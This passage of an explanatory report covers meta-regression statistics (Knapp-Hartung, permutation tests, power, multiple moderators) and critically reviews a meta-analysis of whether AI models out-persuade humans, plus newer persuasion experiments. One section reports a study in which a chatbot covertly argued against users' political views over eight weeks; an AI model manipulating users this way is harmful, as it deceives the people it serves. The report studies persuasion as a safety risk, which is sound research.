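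The slope barely changes from row to row. The p-values differ because the usual test treats whichever estimate of tau it is given as exact. The standard errors of the individual studies are also approximate. Viechtbauer explains in the public dataset's documentation that the 2004 article gives only the total number of pupils in each study, so the calculation assumes two groups of equal size.

### The Knapp-Hartung correction

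Knapp and Hartung proposed a better test in 2003. It is the regression version of the HKSJ interval for an average, and it makes the same two changes. It multiplies the variance of the slope by

s² = sum of w_j × (y_j − fitted value for study j)² / (k − p − 1)

where k is the number of studies. This factor is the q of the HKSJ interval, with distances measured from the line and not from the average. The t distribution has k − p − 1 degrees of freedom, because the line has already used up one piece of information for the intercept and one for each slope.

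With the maximum likelihood estimate of tau, the correction raises the standard error from 0.0071 to 0.0076, which implies an s² of about 1.15. The p-value rises from 0.037 to 0.059, mostly because of the rescaling, since a t distribution with 44 degrees of freedom is nearly normal. The effect of length is no longer significant, but the 95% interval for the effect of ten extra weeks barely changes. It runs from about 0.01 to 0.29 without the correction and from just below zero to 0.30 with it, a difference too small to matter when planning a school year.

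As with averages, the correction matters most when there are few studies. With one moderator and five studies, the slope has to be at least 3.2 standard errors from zero to count as significant.

In *Meta-regression in Stata*, Harbord and Higgins (2008) added the modified version, in which s² cannot fall below 1, to a widely available command. They warn that this version can be unreasonably conservative when there are very few studies.

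### The permutation test

For a meta-regression, the steps of a permutation test are:

1. Fit the meta-regression and record the test statistic, which is the slope divided by its standard error.
2. Keep each study's result together with its standard error, and shuffle the moderator values among the studies.
3. Fit the whole statistical model again, with a new estimate of tau, and record the new statistic.
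4. Repeat this for every possible arrangement, or for several thousand random ones if there are too many.
5. Find the share of arrangements with a statistic at least as extreme as the real one in the same direction, and double it. The result is the p-value.

The doubling is needed because an equally strong slope in the other direction would also have counted as a finding. The lengths of 46 programmes can be arranged in more ways than any computer could try, so Viechtbauer and colleagues used 100,000 random shuffles. The p-value was 0.052, again not significant.

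Shuffling makes a much bigger difference in Higgins's smallest example, three invented trials whose results fall almost exactly on a line when he plots them against duration. The usual test gives a p-value below 0.0001. But three durations can be arranged in only six ways, and a third of these give a relationship at least as strong, so the permutation p-value is 0.33. For the 13 vaccine trials and latitude, shuffling raises the p-value from 0.012 to 0.054.

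The number of arrangements also limits how small a p-value can get. Four different moderator values can be arranged in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. Even if the real arrangement gives the strongest slope, the p-value is 2/24, or 0.083, so four studies can never produce a significant result. Five values can be arranged in 120 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/120, or 0.017.

Yes-or-no moderators, such as whether participants had laboratory training, need more studies than this. Swapping the values of two studies that both have the feature changes nothing, so there are fewer distinct arrangements, as software documentation on Quantargo points out. The smallest possible p-values are:

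| Studies | Every study has a different value | Yes-or-no feature, split as evenly as possible |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.017 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.0004 | 0.057 |
| 8 | 0.00005 | 0.029 |

With a yes-or-no feature, a significant result requires at least eight studies. The Knapp-Hartung test can give a p-value below 0.05 with only four, but it assumes that the true effects are normally distributed around the regression line, and four studies are too few to check that.

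The limit applies only to shuffling whole studies. Researchers with individual participants' records can do many more shuffles. *A studentized permutation test for the treatment effect in individual participant data* (2025) used 10,000 shuffles in simulated sets of four studies. However, that test is for a treatment's overall effect, not for moderators.

### What shuffling takes for granted

A permutation test assumes that the studies are exchangeable, meaning that if length made no difference, every way of pairing the 46 lengths with the 46 results would be equally likely. This is true by design in a randomised trial, but nobody assigned lengths to the writing programmes at random, so the assumption can fail here. Suppose one research team ran five of the studies, all of them long and all with the same generous marking. Shuffling scatters those five lengths among unrelated studies, which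 makes the real pattern look rarer than it is.

The Knapp-Hartung test needs the stronger assumption that the studies are a random sample from a larger population of studies. Viechtbauer and colleagues consider the permutation test more appropriate when this assumption is implausible. The assumption is implausible for uplift research, where the available studies are the ones that somebody paid for and published.

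### How often each test is wrong

To compare the tests, Viechtbauer and colleagues simulated meta-analyses in which they set the true slope at 0, 0.2 or 0.5 and residual tau at 0, 0.28 or 0.57. Each meta-analysis had 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 studies, with an average of 30, 50 or 100 participants per study. They ran 10,000 meta-analyses for each of the 135 combinations.

When the true slope is zero, a sound test should give a significant result for the moderator 5% of the time. The usual test did so too often whenever there was residual heterogeneity, especially with few studies, and its error rate fell only slowly towards 5% as studies were added. When there was no residual heterogeneity (tau = 0), its error rate was slightly below 5%. The Knapp-Hartung and permutation tests gave nearly identical results, with error rates close to 5% in every condition. The version of Knapp-Hartung that keeps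 s² at 1 or above had too low an error rate, especially with few studies and no heterogeneity. Viechtbauer and colleagues recommend the version without that floor for most purposes, because it performs as well as the permutation test and is far quicker to compute.

Two other tests did worse. The likelihood ratio test, which compares how well the model fits the data with and without the moderator, performed much like the usual test. The Huber-White test, which estimates the standard error from the observed scatter, gave too many false positives at every level of heterogeneity. In the writing data, it gave the smallest p-value of any test, 0.016.

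*The Effects of Writing on Learning in Science, Social Studies, and Mathematics* (Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay, 2020) pooled 56 experiments and found an average effect of 0.30. Writing helped pupils in elementary, middle and high school equally, whereas the 2004 analysis had found smaller benefits in grades 6 to 8. Features of the writing activities, the instruction and the assessment did not moderate the effect either. The two analyses chose their studies by different rules, so the disagreement doesn't prove that any of the 2004 moderators were flukes, but it fits the suspicion that some were.

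### How many studies it takes to find a real moderator

Avoiding false positives is only half of the problem. A test also needs power, which is the chance of detecting a moderator that really matters, and researchers often aim for 80%. In the simulations, the moderator had a standard deviation of 1 across studies, so a slope of 0.2 means that the true effect rises by 0.2 for each standard deviation of the moderator. The number of studies required for roughly 80% power was:

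| True slope | Residual tau | Share of heterogeneity the moderator explains | Studies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 33% | About 40 |
| 0.2 | 0.57 | 11% | Up to 80 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 76% | About 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 44% | About 20 |

Even a study feature that explains a third of the real differences between studies' results takes about 40 studies to find reliably. At the price of the Active Site biology trial, 40 trials would cost $76 million.

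When results vary between trials for reasons other than the feature being tested, adding trials helps more than enlarging them, because each trial is only one data point for testing the feature. Hempel, Miles and colleagues (2013), in *Risk of bias*, simulated yes-or-no moderators in sets of 5 to 200 trials. Without this residual heterogeneity, only the total number of participants mattered, and 20 trials of 500 people were about as good as 100 trials of 100. With a tau of 0.32 and a true difference of 0.2 between trials with and without the feature, 50 trials of 50 people had a power of about 45%. Making each trial ten times as large raised this to only 55%, while doubling the number of 50-person trials raised it to about 75%.

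A meta-regression is also more likely to detect a feature's effect when the feature is neither very common nor very rare. Hempel and colleagues ran another simulation to match a real collection of trials with a tau of about 0.53, again with a true difference of 0.2. With 200 trials, power was 75% when half of them had the feature, 57% when a fifth did, and 32% when only a tenth did. If one uplift study in ten used a specialised biological AI model, a meta-regression would be very unlikely to show whether that made a difference. Hempel and colleagues therefore warn against reading a negative result as evidence that a feature has no effect.

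More flexible methods have the same problem. *Variable selection in linear mixed model meta-regression with suspected interaction effects* (2026) compared several ways of choosing moderators that matter only in combination. In most settings, regression trees, which sort studies into groups automatically, missed many more of the real combinations than other methods did. The number of studies largely explained this, which fits earlier advice that one regression tree method works best with more than 40 studies.

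### Testing several moderators

Analysts usually have several candidate moderators, meaning study features that might explain the results. Higgins and Thompson examined the resulting risk of false positives in a 2004 paper, *Controlling the risk of spurious findings from meta-regression*. The risk grows when there are few studies, when their results are heterogeneous and when analysts try many moderators. The paper proposes permutation tests as a safeguard, including a version that adjusts for the number of moderators.

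Harbord and Higgins later replaced the adjustment with a simpler one. In each shuffle, the computer keeps every study's moderator values together, so moderators that are correlated in the real data stay correlated. It calculates a statistic for each moderator and records only the largest. A moderator's adjusted p-value is the share of shuffles in which this largest statistic is at least as large as the moderator's statistic in the real data. It therefore measures how surprising the finding is, given that the analyst tested several moderators.

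Their example is a set of ten trials of exercise as a treatment for depression, with five moderators in one equation:

| Feature of the trial | Usual test | Knapp-Hartung | Permutation | Permutation, adjusted for five moderators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeared only as an abstract | 0.0006 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.089 |
| Duration | 0.01 | 0.064 | 0.056 | 0.201 |
| Analysed everyone it randomised | 0.24 | 0.301 | 0.311 | 0.721 |
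| Concealed who would get which treatment | 0.25 | 0.311 | 0.313 | 0.736 |
| PhD thesis | 0.98 | 0.977 | 0.978 | 1.000 |

After adjusting for the small number of studies, there is only weak evidence that trials available only as abstracts had different results. The slope is 3.4 standard errors from zero, which would be overwhelming evidence by the usual test. But ten studies and five moderators leave only four degrees of freedom, and with so few, a value of 3.4 is much less remarkable. The estimate of residual tau was zero, so on paper the five moderators explained all of the heterogeneity, but this is more a result of fitting six coefficients to ten results than evidence about exercise.

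Higgins and Thompson's original method compared the second-largest real statistic with the second-largest in each shuffle, the third with the third, and so on. In this example it gave the concealment feature a p-value of 0.10, lower than the 0.25 from the usual test. An adjustment for testing several features should never strengthen a finding, and Harbord and Higgins dropped the method partly for that reason.

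The newer adjustment still depends on the analyst's choices. If the analyst fits five separate equations with one moderator each, the adjusted p-value for abstracts is 0.043 instead of 0.089. The adjustment also covers only the moderators that the analyst enters. The original review of exercise trials considered eight moderators, and Higgins and Thompson selected five of them. Multiplying the permutation p-value by eight, a cruder and stricter correction, would give about 0.19.

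### When permutation changes little

Real analyses do not always look this bad. In *An empirical study using permutation-based resampling in meta-regression*, Gagnier, Moher and colleagues (2012) tested the method on five sets of 20 to 25 trials of herbal medicines, one on St John's wort for depression and four on garlic and blood fats. For each set they began with several moderators and dropped the weakest until only significant ones remained, once with ordinary p-values and once with permutation p-values. Both procedures kept the same moderators in all five sets. Of the nine p-values in the final equations, seven were slightly larger with permutation and two were the same. None crossed 0.05, though one rose from 0.033 to 0.047.

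This is good evidence that permutation tests don't eliminate every finding, but weaker evidence that the usual test is safe. Gagnier and colleagues took their ordinary p-values from a t distribution, which already corrects part of the problem, and their sets of studies were several times larger than any in uplift research. Dropping weak moderators one by one is also a search for significant results, and neither method adjusts the p-values of the remaining moderators for that search.

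### The rule of ten studies per moderator

Cochrane's handbook also gives the rule of thumb of ten studies for each moderator. In the chapter *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) advise against meta-regression with fewer than ten studies, and add that even ten per moderator will be too few if the moderator is unevenly distributed. According to Higgins's slides, some people accept five.

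The rule rests on little evidence. Gagnier and colleagues trace it to simulations of logistic and Cox regression, which predict events such as deaths from data on individual patients. Those simulations suggested ten events per variable, rather than ten studies. Viechtbauer (2022), replying in a mailing-list thread titled *rule of thumb miminum number of studies per factor level meta-regression*, knew of no empirical support for the rule and suspected that people had borrowed it from other contexts. Geissbühler, Hincapié and colleagues (2021), in *Most published meta-regression analyses based on aggregate data suffer from methodological pitfalls*, cite work suggesting that ordinary linear regression needs far fewer observations per variable, but say it is unclear whether this applies to meta-regression.

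Ten studies are certainly not enough for good power. If each study has 50 people, tau is 0.28 and the true slope is 0.2, a rough calculation puts the Knapp-Hartung test's chance of detecting the moderator at about one in four. The estimated slope would have to be above 0.3, or 1.5 times the true slope, to be significant. An analyst with ten such studies will therefore usually miss a real moderator, and will overestimate its effect when the test does detect it.

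The rule is still useful as a warning against equations with almost as many coefficients as studies. Geissbühler and colleagues examined 81 published meta-regressions and found that 17% had fewer than five studies per moderator. In AI research, an analysis of seven papers on persuasion fitted six coefficients, which is too many whatever the exact threshold.

### Confounding and averages

A meta-regression can pass all of these tests and still mislead. Deeks and colleagues give the example of bone marrow transplants for leukaemia, where the donor is often a brother or sister. An analysis might find that transplants work better with donors of a certain age. The patient's age probably explains this, and the donor's age is similar because siblings are usually born within a few years of each other. A permutation test would correctly indicate that the association is not a fluke, but it could not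 identify which age was responsible. The same problem arises with latitude in the vaccine trials, since latitude itself presumably does not affect how well a vaccine works.

A pattern across study averages may also not hold for individuals within the studies. For example, uplift studies whose participants are more experienced on average might find larger effects even if beginners gain the most from AI within every study, because the studies may differ in other ways. Statisticians call the mistake of inferring individual patterns from study averages the ecological fallacy, and Geissbühler and colleagues found that 65% of published meta-regressions were open to it.

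Better trials can solve both problems, though more shuffling can't. Deeks and colleagues consider conclusions about a drug's dose much firmer when researchers randomise people to different doses within a study and similar studies find the same pattern. Uplift researchers could likewise randomly assign participants to an older or a newer AI model, or to two or eight weeks of access. The groups would then have the same tasks, graders and recruitment, so a difference between them would be evidence about the AI model or the time allowed.

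## AI and human persuaders: the average of seven papers

Persuasion is one of the few potentially dangerous AI capabilities with enough experiments for a published meta-analysis. An AI system that changes minds better than people do could help with election interference, fraud or propaganda. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled experiments that compared AI models with human persuaders. Its effect size is the AI's lead over human persuaders, in Hedges' g, so a positive value means that the AI was more persuasive. This is not a measure of uplift, because nobody in these comparisons has to do a task with the AI's help.

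### From 199 records to 12 effect sizes

The search covered five databases up to 22 May 2025 and was limited to papers with both a word for persuasion and a term for AI in the title. It returned 199 records, or 112 without duplicates. Screening by title and abstract removed 63 of these. Of the remaining 49 papers, 38 had an unsuitable design, such as one with no valid comparison between AI and human messages. Another four did not report enough statistics, and their authors did not supply the missing figures when asked. That left seven papers with 17,422 participants and 12 effect sizes.

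Searching only titles is risky. A persuasion experiment may well have a title about vaccines or conspiracy theories that never mentions persuasion. The strict criteria did keep out studies with no human persuader at all, but the seven papers are still very unlike one another:

| What participants saw | AI model | Outcome | Participants per effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live chat during a paid quiz | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Choosing the suggested answer | 708 |
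| Political conversation | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Attitude change | 3,900 and 4,511 |
| Live debate, with or without personalised arguments | GPT-4 | Attitude change | 300 and 300 |
| Story about health | GPT-4 | Policy support; intended behaviour | 348; 386 |
| Propaganda text | GPT-3 | Agreement | 4,116 |
| Pro-vaccination message | GPT-3 | How effective the message seemed | 802 and 443 |
| Message about a policy | GPT-3; GPT-3.5 | Policy support | 600; 1,008 |

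*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) tested persuaders who steered quiz-takers towards right or wrong answers. Following bad advice cost the quiz-takers money. In the vaccination study, people only rated how effective a message seemed, which is much weaker evidence that it changed anyone's mind. The human persuasion that AI was compared with also varied, from a live opponent with a cash incentive to a campaign advertisement of less than a minute. Analysts can convert all of these results to g, but the results would still measure different things.

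### The average and the prediction interval

The pooled g was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093 and an I-squared of 76%. The interval excludes an average lead of 0.1 for either AI or people, which is fairly good evidence that the average lead in such experiments was close to zero. This doesn't show that AI and people were equally persuasive in each experiment.

Hölbling and colleagues write that they calculated the confidence interval "to quantify the expected range of true effects", but that range is given by a prediction interval. A confidence interval shows only how precise the estimate of the average is, so it shrinks towards a single point as studies accumulate, while a prediction interval stays wide if true effects differ.

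The article gives no prediction interval, but its published figures are enough for an approximate one:

1. The confidence interval is 0.141 wide. Dividing by 2 × 1.96 gives a standard error of 0.036 for the average.
2. If all 12 effects had equal weight, the square of that standard error would be (τ² + s²)/12, where s² is the typical chance variance of one result. So τ² + s² is about 12 × 0.036², or 0.0155.
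3. I-squared is τ² as a share of τ² + s². So τ² is about 0.76 × 0.0155, or 0.0118, and tau is about 0.11.
4. A new study's true effect can miss the estimated average because true effects vary and because the average itself is uncertain. The combined standard deviation is √(0.0118 + 0.0013), or about 0.114.
5. The usual formula multiplies this by a quantile of the t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of effects. For 12 effects the quantile is 2.23, which gives 0.02 ± 0.26.

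The approximate prediction interval therefore runs from −0.23 to 0.28, nearly four times as wide as the confidence interval. The 12 effects did not have equal weight, but this matters little, since calculating the chance variance from the numbers of participants gives a tau of about 0.10.

The multiplier is largely a convention. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* that the choice of k − 2 has no convincing theoretical basis. The statistical software that Hölbling and colleagues used defaults to the normal multiplier of 1.96, which would give an interval from −0.20 to 0.25.

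Even if a company's new AI system resembled those in the seven papers, the company could not tell from them whether the system would out-persuade people. Either side could have a true lead of perhaps a quarter of a standard deviation. Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, propose also reporting the share of comparable studies in which a treatment should help or harm. If true effects follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.02 and a tau of 0.11, the AI would be ahead in about 58% of comparable settings. It would lead by more than 0.1 in about 24% and trail by more than 0.1 in about 13%. The average of 0.02 doesn't show the 24%, which matters to a safety team worried about the most persuasive uses.

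Even this range is less dependable than it looks. According to Mátrai and colleagues, a 95% prediction interval covers 95% of true effects only on average over many meta-analyses. With few studies, most such intervals cover nearly all true effects but some cover far too few, and a reader cannot tell which kind a published interval is.

### Twelve effects are not twelve studies

Five of the seven papers contributed two effect sizes each. Hölbling and colleagues took only one effect per experiment and treated all 12 as independent. But two experiments in one paper usually share a research team and recruitment site, and often an AI model and a way of measuring persuasion. If a team's method favours the AI in one experiment, it will probably favour it in the other too.

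A three-level model allows for this by splitting heterogeneity into two parts:

y_ij = μ + v_i + u_ij + e_ij

Here y_ij is effect j from paper i, and v_i is the shared amount by which the true effects in that paper differ from the overall mean μ. The term u_ij is the additional difference specific to effect j, and e_ij is chance error. The ordinary random-effects model leaves out v_i, so it treats two effects from the same paper as if they came from different papers.

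Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between two effects from the same paper. With five such pairs, and equal weight for every effect, the standard error of the average is multiplied by √((12 + 10ρ)/12). A correlation of 0.5 would raise it from 0.036 to 0.043, and a perfect correlation would raise it to 0.049. In that worst case, the confidence interval for the average would run from about −0.07 to 0.12, so there would still be no clear difference between AI and human persuaders. The prediction interval would widen to roughly −0.28 to 0.33, since there would in effect be only seven results.

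Dependence among the results is a bigger problem for a positive finding than for a null one, because a modestly wider confidence interval can then include zero. It also affects every rule that requires a minimum number of studies, including those for detecting publication bias.

### Two tests for missing studies

If journals reject results that aren't statistically significant, they will reject small studies most often, because a small study needs a large effect to reach significance. The small studies that are published will then show larger effects than the big ones. Egger's test checks for this pattern. *Evaluating methods for testing publication bias in meta-analyses with confounding covariates* describes the test as a meta-regression in which the moderator is each study's standard error. A slope far from zero means that small and large studies show different effects.

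Trim-and-fill starts from a funnel plot, which shows each result against its precision. Without bias, the results should form a roughly symmetrical funnel around the average. The procedure removes the most extreme results on the crowded side until the rest look symmetrical, and recalculates the centre. It then puts the removed results back, adds a mirror image of each one on the other side, and takes a new average.

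Egger's test was significant for the seven papers (p = 0.018), but trim-and-fill added no studies. Hölbling and colleagues conclude that the risk of publication bias is low. They point out that the funnel plot looks symmetrical apart from one small study in which the AI had a very large lead, probably because it personalised its arguments.

That explanation is plausible, but small studies may also differ from large ones for reasons unrelated to publication. The four smallest samples, with 300 to 386 participants, are also the only four that tested GPT-4. If GPT-4 was more persuasive than the other AI models, Egger's test would give the same result as if journals had rejected small studies in which humans won, and no test on these 12 numbers can separate the two explanations.

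Egger's test also finds asymmetry too often, according to simulations cited in *Targeted school-based interventions for improving reading and mathematics for students*, a systematic review that added a corrected version of the test for this reason. One cause is that the standard error of g depends partly on g itself. *The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* handles this by also running the test on sample size. The problem is minor for the persuasion studies, because with 300 participants a g of 0.4 adds only about 2% to the variance.

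Trim-and-fill added no studies, but this is weak evidence against publication bias, because a dozen scattered results can look symmetrical by chance even when others are missing. *The Effectiveness of Positive Psychology Interventions for Promoting Well-being of Adults* cites a common recommendation to draw funnel plots only with at least ten studies, and with more when heterogeneity is high. The meta-analysis meets this minimum only if one counts its 12 effects rather than its seven papers. Publication bias therefore remains an open question. Its likely direction is also unclear, since a finding that AI beats people and a finding that it doesn't could both make a good headline.

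### How the choice of studies changes the answer

An earlier preprint of the meta-analysis, *The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, covered eight studies and 20,184 participants, with an average effect of 0.01 and an I-squared of 65%. The published version has one fewer study, a slightly higher average and an I-squared of 76%. Both versions have 12 effect sizes, so the team must have added at least one effect from another paper when it dropped the eighth study.

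If the total variation between results had stayed the same, the rise in I-squared from 65% to 76% would correspond to a rise in tau from only 0.10 to 0.11, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the evidence became much less consistent. The average is also stable, at least under small changes. Restricting the published analysis to the nine peer-reviewed effects gives an average of 0.046, and no single omission makes the average significantly different from zero.

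A larger change in the choice of studies does reverse the conclusion. In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) built a system of AI agents that carries out a whole meta-analysis, and tested it on the same question in July 2026. Maier and Feuerriegel worked on both projects. The run took about half an hour and cost about $1.50. It included eight papers with 20 effect sizes and found an average AI lead of 0.143 (interval 0.059 to 0.226).

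Five of the eight papers were also in the human review. Of the other three, one was newer than the review, and one came from a website that the review had not searched. The third was included by the system by mistake, since the paper measured which messages people preferred, not which ones persuaded them. Seven effect sizes appeared in both analyses, but the two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.69, so some of the disagreement comes from how each analysis converted the same experiments to g.

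Taherinezhad and colleagues consider the two averages broadly similar because they differ by less than 0.20. That tolerance is too generous for this question, because an average of −0.18 would also have counted as similar, and it would mean that people were clearly better persuaders than AI. Someone who read only the human review would conclude that there was no clear difference, while someone who read only the automated one would conclude that AI was ahead.

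The automated result is fragile as well. Its papers each contributed an average of 2.5 effects, which the system pooled with an ordinary random-effects model. If effects from the same paper were perfectly correlated, the interval would extend almost to zero.

*Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023) pooled 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants and also found no overall difference. AI was less effective than people at changing what participants intended to do, but not at changing attitudes or actual behaviour. The AI communicators included virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors, and the article came out in August 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. The extra data makes the answer more precise, but the answer is about older AI systems, so it doesn't strongly support the seven-paper average.

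### Newer AI models against better human persuaders

The clearest sign that the evidence has aged is a newer study by some of the researchers behind the table's two political conversation results. Their earlier work had found no significant difference between an AI model and campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) repeated the comparison in August 2025 with four newer AI models. Conversations with each of the four raised support for an immigration policy more than a video of a human advocate did. The average increase was 20.3 percentage points for the conversations and 13.5 for the video.

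Because of a technical fault, the second video, about the minimum wage, appeared as a blank page. Chen and colleagues instead took the effect of an advertisement from their earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the samples. This gave an estimate of 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for AI. The immigration result is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to watch the video or talk to an AI model. Including a second experiment on still newer models, the study had 19,145 participants, more than all seven papers in the meta-analysis combined.

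*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models against much stronger persuaders than a campaign video, in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The AI models followed an information-heavy strategy that had worked best in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025).

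| Human persuaders | Points gained over a neutral chat | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written in their place. None of the estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI average.

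In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, an AI model raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus, and canvassers from a fundraising firm raised them by 6.6%.

These results contradict the seven-paper average if it is read as "AI is about as persuasive as people", but they don't clearly contradict its prediction interval of −0.23 to 0.28. If attitudes had a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points, AI's lead over debaters would be a g of about 0.15 to 0.18, well inside the interval. Its lead over random workers would be 0.27 to 0.33, at or just beyond the upper end.

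The experiments also suggest why older studies found so little. An AI reply averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI models to human length and speed, the lead over coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Seven of the 12 effects in the meta-analysis came from single texts of fewer than 500 words. If much of AI's advantage comes from how much information it can supply, those experiments largely removed that advantage by using short texts.

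When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. A pooled average of immediate effects is therefore weak evidence about lasting effects.

### One open conversation against eight weeks of hints

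All of these experiments start with a person already talking to a persuader or reading a persuasive message. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested an AI model that had to wait for a chance to persuade. They built a chatbot and had people use it for four weeks, then randomly assigned 3,160 of these users to one of three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used the normal chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

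Covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income, these effects correspond to 1 percentage point (interval −1.6 to 3.7) and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Part of the explanation is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. Even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy, 40% of the people it was supposed to influence never encountered the subject. But rarity accounts for only part of the gap, since a passing remark is also a much weaker treatment than a sustained argument. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who received at least one persuasive message by 51 percentage points. Dividing the group's average effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on those the messages reached, which is only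 a fifth of the effect of an open conversation.

The experiment had no human persuaders, so its results don't belong in an average of AI's lead over people, but they do show how much the setting matters. Applying the two-trial formula for tau to 0.034 and 0.36 gives about 0.23, twice the estimate for all seven papers, although both results come from the same pool of participants and concern the same policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate. That conclusion is reasonable when a company secretly changes a chatbot's instructions. It is less reassuring when a campaign or a fraudster openly starts the conversation, because 0.36 is then the more relevant result.

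### Why an average of old models is a poor forecast

Like the average for uplift, a random-effects average of persuasion studies describes a typical past AI model, but developers are trying to make the next model more capable.

If AI's lead changes steadily over time, the true effect of study j is

θ_j = α + βt_j + u_j

where t_j is the release date of its AI model, β is the change per year, α sets the starting level and u_j covers all other differences. A pooled average then describes an AI model with the average release date of those studied. For example, if the lead grows by 0.05 a year and the new AI model is three years newer than that average, the forecast will be 0.15 too low. A hundred more experiments on the old models would narrow the confidence interval and leave this error untouched.

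Five of the 12 effects in the seven papers came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the newest AI model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The search ended in May 2025, and the article appeared that December. By then, Chen and colleagues had collected their data on newer models.

Hölbling and colleagues looked for a trend using a cumulative meta-analysis, which adds studies in order of date and recalculates the average each time. In the studies from 2021 and 2022, people were slightly more persuasive than AI on average. As later studies were added, the average difference moved to about zero and appeared to settle there, slightly in AI's favour.

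The method is useful for showing what a reader could have concluded at each date, and whether one early study dominated the picture. It is poor at showing change, because every new average still includes all the old studies. Here are five invented studies of equal weight in which AI improves by the same amount each year:

| Year | AI's lead in that year's study | Cumulative average |
|---|---|---|
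| 2021 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 2022 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| 2023 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| 2024 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| 2025 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The cumulative average rises half as fast as the true lead and ends at "no difference" in the year when AI is ahead by 0.20. The curve could look nearly the same if the true lead had been zero all along and the first studies had happened to favour people. Plotting each study separately against the release date of its AI model would at least make the two cases look different.

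Even a clear upward trend would not prove that AI models had become more persuasive. Taherinezhad and colleagues present their cumulative plot as evidence that persuasive power rose with the models' capabilities. Hölbling and colleagues interpret theirs more cautiously, noting that later studies also used more back-and-forth conversation and more personalisation, so the shift may reflect how researchers deployed the models rather than the models themselves.

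## Why persuasion results differ: six coefficients fitted to seven papers

Across the seven papers that compared AI with human persuaders, AI's average lead was close to zero, but the results varied more than chance would explain. Hölbling and colleagues examined whether three features of the experiments could explain the variation: the AI model, the format (a single message or a conversation) and the topic. An answer would help a safety team decide what to test first. If conversation is what makes AI persuasive, for example, a company should test its chatbot's conversations before the leaflets it can write.

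### One feature at a time, then all three

Because there were so few results, the researchers merged categories. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 became GPT-3.x, two versions of Claude became Claude 3.x, and the quiz and propaganda studies became "other" topics. The researchers ran a separate meta-regression for each feature, and none was significant (p = 0.60 for AI model, 0.53 for format and 0.34 for topic).

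They then put all three features into one equation with six coefficients. The intercept is AI's expected lead in a conversation between GPT-4 and a person about health. Each of the five slopes is the change in that lead, in Hedges' g, when one feature differs:

| Coefficient | Tested alone | Tested jointly | Standard error | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | | 0.442 | 0.115 | 0.217 to 0.667 | <0.001 |
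| Single message, not conversation | −0.048 | −0.494 | 0.140 | −0.768 to −0.220 | <0.001 |
| Other topic, not health | −0.147 | −0.271 | 0.081 | −0.429 to −0.112 | 0.001 |
| Politics, not health | −0.039 | −0.221 | 0.083 | −0.384 to −0.059 | 0.008 |
| GPT-3.x, not GPT-4 | −0.06 | 0.219 | 0.103 | 0.017 to 0.420 | 0.033 |
| Claude 3.x, not GPT-4 | −0.10 | −0.236 | 0.087 | −0.406 to −0.065 | 0.007 |

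(The last four columns all refer to the joint equation.)

All five slopes were now significant. The features accounted for 82% of the variance between true effects (R-squared), so tau fell from about 0.11 to about 0.05.

The slopes also changed a lot between the two analyses. The slope for format became ten times larger, and the slope for GPT-3.x changed sign, so the older AI models now looked more persuasive than GPT-4. This can happen when real moderators hide each other's effects. It is also a common symptom of overfitting, in which an equation has so many coefficients that it fits chance patterns in a particular dataset.

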